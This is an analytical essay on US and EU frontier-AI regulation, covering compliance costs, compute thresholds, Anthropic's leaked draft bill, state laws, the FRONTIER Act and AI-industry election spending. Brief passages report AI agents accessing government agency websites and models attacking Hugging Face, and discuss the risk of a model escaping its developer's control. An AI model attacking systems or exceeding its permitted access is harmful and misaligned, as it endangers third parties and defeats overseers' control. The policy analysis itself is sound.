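Suppose compliance costs $20 million a year. The figure is invented, but any fixed cost would produce the same pattern.

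| | Revenue per quarter | Compliance cost as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Small developer | $10 million | 50% |
| Mid-sized developer | $150 million | 3.3% |
| Large developer | $10 billion | 0.05% |

The small developer would probably give up or sell itself to a bigger one. An exemption for companies earning under $500 million a year would prevent that, but it wouldn't help the mid-sized developer, which earns $600 million a year and would carry a burden 67 times as heavy, relative to its revenue, as the large one. Sacks talks mostly about start-ups, but his argument is probably strongest for mid-sized companies, since they are the most likely to challenge the leaders soon.

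He adds that the burden is lightest for a company that sells a single family of models, and that the plan "does not work at all" for the many small custom models that businesses now use. If a thorough evaluation cost $500,000, a company with two models would pay $1 million, and one with 40 custom models for banks and hospitals would pay $20 million. That would be a serious problem if a law covered every custom model. But most are adaptations of someone else's model, so a sensible law could require testing only of what the adaptation changed, or exempt the weaker models.

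VandeHei and Allen also cite the safety advocates' counterargument that small models carry risks too, especially models that anyone can download and customise. This is a reason to test some small models, but it doesn't solve the problem of who pays.

### Which companies a compute threshold catches

Rules usually exempt small models by setting a compute threshold. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens of text needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under a threshold of 10²⁵. Training the same model on 17 trillion tokens would put it over.

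Training at that level is no longer very expensive. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly the rate of Nvidia's H100 in a training run, would take about 7 million hours to perform 10²⁵. A company could rent 5,000 such chips at $2 per chip per hour and finish in two months for about $14 million. A $20 million compliance bill would more than double its costs. For a run 100 times as large, the chips alone would cost $1.4 billion, and the same bill would add 1.4%.

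A fixed line also catches more companies over time. Suppose every developer's largest training run grows fourfold each year. One developer is now at 2 × 10²⁴ operations, a fifth of the line, and another is at 10²³, a hundredth of it. The year in which each one crosses depends on what happens to the line:

| Threshold | Developer at 2 × 10²⁴ now | Developer at 10²³ now |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 10²⁵ | Year 2 | Year 4 |
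| Doubles every year | Year 3 | Year 7 |
| Rises fourfold every year | Never | Never |

A rising threshold would therefore answer Sacks's objection, but a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations doesn't become harmless because larger ones exist. A threshold meant to cover models that can help make a weapon should stay fixed, or even fall as training methods improve, while one meant to address what the newest and least understood models might do can rise with them. Most proposals are meant to deal with both dangers, so no single threshold suits them.

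A revenue test applies to the company instead of the model, so it exempts a start-up that trains one large model on a modest budget. On its own, it would also exempt a company with $3 billion from investors and nothing yet to sell, which is presumably why Anthropic's published framework counts research spending as well. Any sharp threshold gives a company some reason to stay just below it.

### Cohere's complaint

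Cohere, a Canadian company that sells AI systems to banks, telecoms companies and defence ministries, objected on other grounds. In *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, a response to the September calls for pacing, its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, agrees that AI needs guardrails and says the dispute is over who writes them. He argues that a handful of dominant companies want an exemption from competition law so they can set the safety standards and decide how fast the technology advances, which he calls a cartel.

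Gomez's main precedent is credit rating, which Nguyen and her colleagues also treat as a warning. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission gave three agencies a special status under its capital rules, without publishing criteria for how others could qualify. Twenty-five years later there were still only three, he writes, and they later gave top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 crisis.

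The commission did admit several more agencies in the 1980s and 1990s, but mergers brought the number back down to three. In 2006 Congress replaced the informal system with open registration. That was sensible, but it did little to weaken the same three agencies, which still issue well over 90% of ratings.

Gomez also cites a 1985 European exemption from competition law for carmakers, who had argued that they needed control over who sold and serviced cars because cars were complex and dangerous. In 2002, European regulators made the exemption conditional on carmakers giving independent garages technical information. The regulators could do this without lowering car safety standards, which suggests that a government can accept a company's argument about danger and still refuse it control over the market.

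Both examples count against letting the leading developers choose who may evaluate models. They bear much less on whether a public agency should be able to block a model. Cohere competes with larger developers and would gain from rules that did not apply to it, but that interest doesn't refute Gomez's argument, just as Anthropic's interests don't refute Amodei's.

### The leaked Anthropic bill

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft is better evidence than an essay because it shows what law the company would accept. Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, noted that Anthropic's name does not appear in the bill's 37 pages, though the company soon confirmed the draft was its own. The text was unfinished, with an empty findings section and some penalties left blank.

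The bill's compute threshold is 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. Developers would have to count later fine-tuning as well as the original training run, which could affect start-ups. If a start-up took an open model trained with 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations and added 6 × 10²³ of its own, the total would be 1.01 × 10²⁵, and lawyers could argue over whether it had become a frontier developer. The bill also has a separate test of $500 million in revenue, and Rijo says the main duties fall on the biggest developers.

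Outside evaluators would grade the models every 180 days. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they would register with the Commerce Department and that the developer could pay them, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. They would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk.

The government could block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent, and involved more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court in Washington, which could suspend the model for 45 days at first. No other agency or official could suspend a model.

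States would lose the power to set their own rules on safety disclosure, incident reporting and evaluation, but would keep their laws on subjects such as child safety, privacy and consumer protection.

### Too weak, or too broad?

Safety advocates compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan had introduced in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker and wrote that it arguably makes a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. Evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer developers the least bothersome audit at the lowest price.

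Cheap audits would at least lower the fixed cost for smaller developers, so the draft avoids the closed list of evaluators that Gomez objects to. It keeps the other problem with credit ratings, because the company being audited still chooses and pays its auditor. Published qualifications that any firm could apply to meet would address both problems, but audits would cost somewhat more.

Under the draft, the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. It would also have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model alone. His criticism is slightly unfair, since the court must already have found a risk of serious harm, but a judge could still give too little weight to the size of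 that harm.

The requirement that a risk be imminent may be a bigger obstacle. Suppose an evaluator finds a 10% chance that a model will escape within a year and do $20 billion of damage. The expected loss is $2 billion, but nobody can say that the escape is about to happen. The attack on Hugging Face wouldn't have met the damage test either, so a court applying this standard might have to ignore it, even though it was a warning of something worse.

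Hashim also objected that Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model. With state laws on the same subjects gone, only Congress could tighten the rules. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, said that a law overriding many state safety laws should at least create a federal system "that can evolve in time".

Sacks made the opposite criticism of the draft. In a post on 17 October, quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he said that some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies, but warned that as written it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

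He and the safety advocates could both be right, because he objected to which developers the bill would cover, while they objected to what the government could do to the developers it covered. As training runs grow, many more developers will cross the 10²⁵ threshold. How much that would hurt them depends on what the bill requires of developers below the revenue line. If the costly duties apply only above that line, the bill would do little harm to most of Silicon Valley for some time.

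Small rivals would benefit from the draft's revenue test and loose rules for evaluators, so it is poor evidence that Anthropic wants to shut them out. It is much stronger evidence that a company can weaken rules it says it wants, because it omits an emergency power that Anthropic's published framework had included as one option. Under that option, an agency could act first in an emergency and defend its order in court afterwards.

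It also points to a motive that the usual charge leaves out. Hashim thought the draft came from a company protecting itself after a capricious administration had targeted it. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes the company's fear of the executive branch easy to understand. But the same limits would protect every other developer, including one that really was about to cause a disaster.

### Anthropic's reply

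*Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) reported that the leak put Anthropic on the defensive. A spokesperson at first stood by the draft, telling Politico that it contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

Within days, Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, gave a longer answer, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino wrote that the draft turned the company's published framework into legislative language because federal policymakers wanted to see it as a bill. He added that it left out some things Anthropic hoped would become law, such as Amodei's ideas on pacing, which were too new.

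Cimino made his largest concession on state laws. He said Anthropic wanted Congress to override them only in return for a very strong federal standard. He also promised to make clearer that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He said the damage thresholds came from California law, but accepted that it was probably time to review them.

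He defended the role of the courts, arguing that the power to halt a model needs safeguards against abuse and that a judge could act quickly, as in workplace safety emergencies. He agreed that the bar for using the power shouldn't be so high that the government never does.

Mowshowitz answered that a mistake with frontier AI, unlike an ordinary workplace hazard, might be impossible to undo. He also pointed out that in a workplace emergency the government can get a temporary court order without first notifying the employer. He wants officials to be able to take a model down immediately and argue about it afterwards. He noted that they had in effect already done this with Anthropic's Fable 5, but in an improvised way that damaged relations with allies. A formal power that a company could quickly challenge in court would be better, and it would still give Anthropic some of the protection it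 wants.

In December, Amodei said that the draft had gone too far and that he hadn't read it. If he hadn't read it, he can't have been knowingly asking for one thing in public and another in private. But his company was offering lawmakers this text on the subject he writes about most, and it first responded to the leak by defending the draft. Members of Congress have to judge Anthropic by what its lobbyists propose as well as by Amodei's essays.

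### Do large companies gain more from rules or from having none?

The companies usually answer Sacks by saying that they support rules that bind mainly themselves. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it praised the bill for focusing on large companies and exempting start-ups that "should not bear unnecessary regulatory burdens". That support counts against the idea that it wanted to crush small competitors.

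Anthropic's support for the law counts for less as a sign of sacrifice because, by Anthropic's own account, the law would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier developers already followed. If one company already spends $20 million a year on evaluations and a large rival spends nothing, a law requiring them costs the first company nothing extra and the rival $20 million. Karpf makes this complaint about Amodei's September plan, arguing that Amodei wants the government to make everyone adopt the testing and auditing that Anthropic already has. A company's support for a rule would be more telling if the rule made it change its own conduct, as the proposed 60-day wait would do to Anthropic.

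The large developers also disagree with one another about regulation, which makes a joint plan to close the market less likely. Anthropic is at odds with Google and OpenAI over a proposal in the Massachusetts Senate to require independent evaluations every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. This disagreement doesn't rule out regulatory capture by one company.

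Strict rules can also cost a large developer far more than its fixed compliance costs. Suppose the company that earns $10 billion a quarter has a new model that would raise its revenue by 10%. If an agency delays the release by 30 days, the company loses about $330 million in revenue, nearly 17 times its yearly compliance bill in the earlier example. A developer with larger sales generally loses more from the same delay. The fixed-cost argument is therefore stronger against rules that require reports and audits than against the power to stop a release, which is the strictest part of any of these plans.

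That gives the largest companies a good reason to prefer no binding rules at all. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) observes that these companies won the White House accord, which has no public authority to enforce it, just after OpenAI confirmed that its agents had accessed the websites of two government agencies. Companies could also prefer a weak national law to several strong state ones. Anthropic's draft fits that description, and in 2024 the company asked California to soften SB 1047. The letter quoted in the online discussion *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB 1047 amendments* urged "deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement", so that the bill would punish companies for actual catastrophes instead of prescribing how to prevent them.

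### Strict rules that the companies don't write

Sacks treats regulatory capture as a reason to regulate less, but several critics who accept much of the charge draw the opposite conclusion. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks Trump is foolish to say that AI needs no regulation, but doesn't want that regulation to come from Anthropic and OpenAI. Wheeler (2026), in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, wants the developers' decisions to serve the public interest. Gomez said that a "small group of companies in Silicon Valley" shouldn't be in charge of making AI safe, according to The Canadian Press' *Silicon Valley shouldn't self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (2026).

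Karpf gives the most practical reasons for keeping the companies at a distance. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An embedded evaluator with the same skills who earned a fifth of that, $80,000, would sooner or later apply for a job at the company. If the evaluator earned as much as the engineers, the money would probably come from people with a stake in Anthropic. He also cites Lina Khan, the former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the agency could use its existing powers much more aggressively.

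Public money could fund better salaries for evaluators, and a rule could bar them from joining a company they had recently examined. But a long ban would put off some good candidates, and even well-paid officials can come to share the industry's views.

Congress would find it harder to do without the companies' knowledge, because much of what is known about how frontier models fail comes from the people who train them. Despite his criticism, Hashim thought Anthropic's draft was better than the FRONTIER Act on security, models that escape containment, and automated AI research. Lawmakers could borrow those parts and write their own rules on evaluators and on blocking a model.

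## How the companies acted on actual laws

Since 2024, legislators in California, New York, Illinois and Washington, along with regulators in the European Union, have proposed specific rules for frontier developers. The companies have had to decide whether to support each proposal, oppose it, or stay quiet.

### California's SB 1047

California State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. It would also have forbidden them to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass deaths or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. Although developers wouldn't have needed prior approval, the bill was stricter than any AI law California has passed since.

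OpenAI opposed the bill in an August 2024 letter to Wiener, arguing that it would slow innovation and drive engineers and companies out of California, and that Congress should deal with risks to national security. Wiener replied that the bill covered any company doing business in California, so companies couldn't avoid it by moving away, and that OpenAI hadn't criticised a single provision. Two former OpenAI employees, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, complained that Altman had called for regulation but opposed it once there was an actual bill. A company can consistently want a federal licence and oppose a state law, but the argument for waiting for Congress looks weaker now that Congress has gone more than two further years without acting.

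Meta objected that the bill would make California a bad place to develop AI and would discourage open release, since a developer might be held responsible for what other people did with its model. Google also wrote to Wiener with concerns.

Anthropic said in July that it would support the bill only if it was amended. It wanted to remove a proposed state agency and most of the state's power to act before any harm occurred. Legislators accepted many of its requests, and Amodei then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain. Anthropic helped weaken the bill and then gave it lukewarm support, which was still more than any large developer other than Musk's xAI gave. Musk called it "a tough call" and said California should probably pass the bill. It would have covered xAI, although xAI was then behind its rivals and might have gained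 if the rules slowed them down.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it applied only to the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that this could give the public a false sense of security.

### The attempts to ban state laws

In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House for relief from proposed state AI bills, of which it counted 781. In return, companies would voluntarily share data with the federal government, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides*. OpenAI conceded in a footnote to the same submission that only Congress could override state laws, as the National Law Review later pointed out.

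In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed, by a single vote, a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years. The *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists acting for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were urging the Senate to keep the ban. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed it in the *New York Times*, calling it "far too blunt an instrument" because AI was changing too fast for anyone to predict what would be needed in ten years. He wanted Congress to pass a federal transparency standard instead. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

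Supporters then tried to attach a ban to the annual defence bill. That also failed, and House Majority Leader Steve Scalise then promised to "look for other places" for it, according to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* reports that Senate leader John Thune said both sides were "kind of dug in".

Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states and the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered most burdensome. States with those laws could lose some federal broadband money. Sacks helped shape the order. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, objected that an executive order can't override state legislation, a point OpenAI also made in its footnote. The order repealed no state laws, but it could make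 them riskier to pass and more expensive to defend.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Newsom had meanwhile signed SB 53, Wiener's second attempt, exactly a year after he vetoed the first. The law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report incidents, publish a report with each new frontier model, and send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use in-house. It also protects whistleblowers. Unlike the first bill, it doesn't require annual audits or ban unreasonably risky releases. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.01% of quarterly revenue for a developer that takes in $10 billion a quarter.

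Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 three weeks before Governor Newsom signed it. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat a developer as complying with California's rules if it had signed the European code of practice or a testing agreement with the federal government. This would have spared OpenAI duplicate work, but it would also have prevented California from requiring more of those developers than the code or agreement did. Trade groups whose members include Google and Meta lobbied against the bill. After it became law, OpenAI welcomed it as a path towards national rules, and Meta called it a positive step.

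OpenAI also alarmed supporters of SB 53 with a subpoena in its legal fight with Musk. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had campaigned for the bill, said in October 2025 that a sheriff's deputy had come to his door with the subpoena, which sought his private messages about the bill. OpenAI said it was trying to find out whether Musk had funded its critics. That may have been the reason, but such a visit might make a small organisation hesitate to campaign again.

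New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Like SB 1047, the original bill would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Violators would have faced fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Anthropic's Jack Clark thought the bill was too broad and worried that smaller companies could face multimillion-dollar fines for technical mistakes.

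Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. The changes cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million and removed the release ban. New York kept a stricter deadline for incident reports, 72 hours instead of California's 15 days, and created an office to oversee developers. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the final version while still asking for a federal law. The duties take effect in January 2027, so nobody yet knows how strictly New York will enforce them.

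In 2026, Illinois went further with SB 315, which requires outside audits as well as disclosure and reporting. OpenAI endorsed it, which pleasantly surprised even Calvin, according to Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (2026).

### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act binds every company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe, wherever the company is based. The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations pose a "systemic risk", and their developers must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. The code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet these duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing the code gives a developer a clearer route to compliance, but developers that refuse must still obey the Act and show regulators by other means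 that they do.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code. Google warned when signing that parts of the law and the code could slow European AI development and expose trade secrets. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and said other parts of the code would harm innovation. Meta refused to sign. Its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

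Signing added little to these companies' obligations, since most of the duties would have applied anyway. Meta refused to sign in protest at the way Europe interprets the Act, but it is still bound by the Act. The penalties are also much larger than the American ones. From August 2026, the European Commission could fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual sales, or €15 million if that is more. A company with sales of $200 billion could be fined up to $6 billion.

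### The bills before Congress

The main frontier AI bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026. It grew out of their June draft, the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the draft could preempt all three state laws on frontier developers. The Institute for Law & AI considered the draft the best federal attempt so far but said Congress shouldn't pass it as written, because it wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

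According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the revised bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and sorts their developers into three tiers, with each tier adding to the duties of the one below:

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who trains such a model | A public report on each new model; reports of critical safety incidents |
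| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | A published safety framework; a yearly compliance audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside organisation |

The spending is counted over three years. A developer with $600 million in revenue would be exempt from the most demanding checks however much it spent, which partly addresses the complaint that rules fall hardest on mid-sized companies.

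The outside organisation would judge whether a developer had done enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. That standard may be too lenient. Suppose a model is expected to bring $500 billion in benefits but has a 10% chance of causing $2 trillion in damage. The expected loss is $200 billion, so the model would pass, even though most of the victims might get none of the benefits.

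The bill's emergency power is much stronger than the one in Anthropic's leaked draft, because the Commerce Secretary could act without going to court first. The Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use for 45 days on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk. After a full written finding, an order could last 90 days, renewable only with a fresh finding. A developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to a federal court in Washington. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on these grounds, which should prevent improvised orders like the ones in summer 2026, unless officials claimed a different reason.

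Ignoring an emergency order could cost a company up to $10 million per violation per day. In the earlier example of a company with revenue of $10 billion a quarter, a new model that raised revenue by 10% would bring in about $11 million a day. If the company committed only one violation a day, the added revenue would slightly exceed the fine. The bill therefore also needs its criminal penalty for wilful violations.

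*What They're Saying*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, collects warm reactions to the bill. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", though he thought it would be hard to pass. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation praised it as "light-touch". That description fits the disclosure rules but not the power to suspend a model's development, which is strict. The people quoted work for research institutes and advocacy groups, and none of them speaks for a frontier developer. A week before the bill was introduced, OpenAI had said that many provisions of Obernolte and Trahan's earlier proposal were "thoughtful and worthy of support", which left it room to oppose the rest.

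The House sent the bill to two committees the day its sponsors introduced it (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

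Thune, Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating their own bill in the Senate. As Stan reported in September, it would override state AI laws and let companies challenge a blocked release in federal court. The senators hadn't settled how much power the government should have or who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar wants developers to work with government experts. The White House would preempt state laws that impose "undue burdens" in favour of a minimally burdensome national standard, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

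### One national rule or many state ones

Supporters of a single national rule mainly argue that state laws may conflict, that complying with many of them is expensive, and that states lack the expertise.

Conflict between state laws is the weakest of these arguments so far. California gives a developer 15 days to report most serious incidents and New York gives it 72 hours, but a company that reports within 72 hours satisfies both. A true conflict would arise if, for example, one state required a developer to publish the results of a bioweapons test and another made publishing them illegal. The 781 bills that OpenAI counted were proposals, and many had nothing to do with frontier models. By mid-2026 only three states had passed frontier safety laws, and those laws have much in common.

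Cost could become a better argument. If 20 states each required a separate $1 million audit every year, a developer would pay $20 million a year. That fixed cost would burden mid-sized developers far more than the largest ones. States could avoid most of it by accepting one another's audits, and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors would replace the separate audits with a single national one. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) quotes one sponsor, Democrat Scott Peters, welcoming uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork".

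Expertise is the strongest of the three arguments. A state official usually can't see classified intelligence about what a foreign army or terrorist group might do with a model, and few states could hire enough people to test one. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier made a related constitutional case to a House committee in 2025. Frazier cited Hamilton and Madison on the weakness of the early American confederation and argued that AI's threats to national security and economic stability make frontier models a federal matter (*Kevin Frazier Testimony*). The White House similarly calls AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon". These are good reasons for federal experts to run the most sensitive tests, but they don't show that a state would do harm by making a company publish its safety plan or protect an employee who reports a danger.

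One argument for state action is speed. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for state AI laws, expects states to respond to new risks much faster than Congress, and the record so far supports this. SB 53 became law a year after the veto of SB 1047, while Congress was still debating whether states should be allowed to act.

States can also try different rules and copy the ones that work. Illinois added mandatory audits to what California and New York already required. If the ten-year ban had passed, none of the three could have enforced its law, and Congress would have had less experience to draw on for the FRONTIER Act.

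Gulf Today's *AI needs rules and states can’t be forced to wait* (2026), an opinion article, adds that investment in AI is booming, so there is no serious evidence that state rules hold back innovation. The boom shows that the present laws are bearable, but those laws are mild, so it is much weaker evidence of what 50 strict ones would do. The article also disputes the idea that states take Silicon Valley by surprise, because technology companies often help draft the bills.

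### "Reverse federalism"

OpenAI has tried to get a national standard through state laws. Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, set out the plan in July in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026), and calls it "reverse federalism". States would pass laws that mirror one another until they amounted to a national standard, which Congress could then adopt. The laws would all require a published safety framework with risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits.

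Lehane wants to keep states out of national security decisions and highly technical reviews. He warned that "policy creep" would confuse consumers, make laws hard to enforce and divert money from safety, especially at small companies. But he wants states to keep experimenting in areas such as youth protection, electricity and education.

Politico described the plan as a backup strategy, because the industry's push for a favorable federal law was failing. That seems right, though it doesn't make the plan a bad one. In 2025, OpenAI wanted relief from state bills in return for voluntary cooperation, but by July 2026 it was asking states for compulsory audits. In September, according to Forkast, it endorsed four California bills, including SB 813 on independent risk assessments and AB 1405 on standards for AI auditors. In the meantime, its models had attacked Hugging Face, so it also had a damaged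 reputation to repair.

Reverse federalism makes it hard for states to improve on one another's laws, because the laws must match. Suppose 12 states copy the Illinois law and a thirteenth discovers that yearly audits miss problems that evaluations every four months would catch. Under the plan, the thirteenth should wait for the others to agree before requiring the more frequent evaluations. OpenAI has already taken this side in Massachusetts, where it opposes evaluations every four months and Anthropic supports them.

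Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks federal law should mainly be a floor, a minimum that states may exceed. New York could then keep its 72-hour deadline for incident reports even if Congress set a 15-day one. The FRONTIER Act would be a ceiling on the subjects it covers, so it would override New York's deadline and Illinois's audit rules, although Illinois's attorney general could opt in to enforce the federal audit rules. Anthropic's leaked draft would also have been a ceiling, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's view.

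The revised FRONTIER Act would preempt some state laws but leave those on child safety, privacy and consumer protection in place, and the group Public Knowledge now backs the bill because of that change, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. AVERI still wants state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready. The bill gives officials 180 days to write the minimum requirements for safety frameworks and the rules for licensing outside assessors. If preemption began on the first day, developers could face weaker rules than they do now for at least six months.

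### Money in the 2026 elections

The companies and their leaders also tried to influence who would vote on these bills, mostly through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with a candidate. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), which used a tracker run by the writer Molly White.

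Leading the Future, the largest network, supports light regulation and national rules that would override state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife Anna were also among its biggest donors. It started in August 2025 with about $100 million and had a little over $20 million left after the election.

Meta put $65 million into four super PACs of its own, then took back $25 million in July and August. *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that $22 million of the refunds came from the American Technology Excellence Project, which had received $45 million, and $3 million from a group focused on California. Meta called the refunds "adjustments". Brockman reportedly cancelled a planned gift of another $25 million to Leading the Future.

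On the other side, the Public First network wants stronger safeguards. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reported that Amodei gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to Public First Action, a nonprofit associated with the network, on the condition that none of it went on elections. The company had announced a $20 million gift to the nonprofit in February. Even with the condition, Anthropic's money could free other funds for campaigns. If the nonprofit had planned to spend $5 million from other donors on lobbying, it could pay for the lobbying with Anthropic's gift and spend the $5 million on campaigns.

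The biggest contest was the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, where Alex Bores, the assemblyman who co-wrote the RAISE Act, was running. According to Stan, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge put the combined total lower, at $21.3 million. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is weak evidence that voters opposed regulation. OpenAI had supported the final version of Bores's law six months earlier. Its president, Greg Brockman, helped fund the campaign against Bores, though he gave his own money and doesn't control how the network spends it. Still, a state legislator considering an AI bill would probably give more weight to the advertisements than to OpenAI's statement of support.

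After the primaries, Leading the Future became much more cautious. It had spent $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October and about $10 million in total, mostly on seats its candidates were almost certain to win. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) also cites Sledge's finding that the network had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

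Its largest spending in a close race went to Republican Darline Graham, who lost South Carolina's Senate race to Democrat Annie Andrews. Andrews had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Stan put the AI money behind Graham at $4.8 million, while White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counted nearly $4.1 million.

Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but its own record was mixed. It spent $600,000 opposing Gabe Evans, a Republican congressman from Colorado, who lost. It spent $960,000 to help Rhett Marques win a Republican primary in Alabama, but he lost in November. Most Republicans backed by either network in the closest races lost.

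Democrats won both chambers, so many of these candidates might have lost whatever the networks did. The results show that AI money couldn't rescue candidates in a bad year for their party. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger about data centres with helping the Democrats, and voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. But people who object to data centres because of noise and higher electricity bills don't necessarily care who audits frontier models, so the results don't show the new Congress which safety law voters want.

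### Where each company stood

In the table, a dash means the company took no prominent public position of its own. "Changed" covers companies that changed their minds and companies that came to accept a law after legislators changed the text.

| Company | SB 1047 (2024) | Ten-year ban on state laws (2025) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE Act (2025) | EU code (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Changed: sought amendments, then gave cautious support | Opposed | Supported | Changed: criticised the first version, supported the last | Signed |
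| OpenAI | Opposed | Had asked for federal preemption | Changed: sought a way around it, then welcomed it | Supported the final version | Signed |
| Google | Opposed | Lobbied for it | — | — | Signed, with reservations |
| Meta | Opposed | Lobbied for it | Changed: praised it once it was law, after its trade groups had opposed it | — | Refused |
| Microsoft | — | Lobbied for it | — | — | Signed |
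| xAI | Supported by Musk | — | — | — | Signed the safety chapter only |

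## How positions changed from 2023 to 2026

On 30 May 2023, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. All three still describe the danger in similar terms, but they have changed the remedies they propose, Altman more than once.

An executive who starts asking for a new rule may have decided that AI is more dangerous than it seemed. Or the executive may have believed this all along but now find the rule a more promising remedy, or may be emphasizing an old view because a new audience wants to hear it. The executive could use the same words in each case, so it helps to check when the change came and what the executive gave up by making it. The four most common explanations predict changes at different times.

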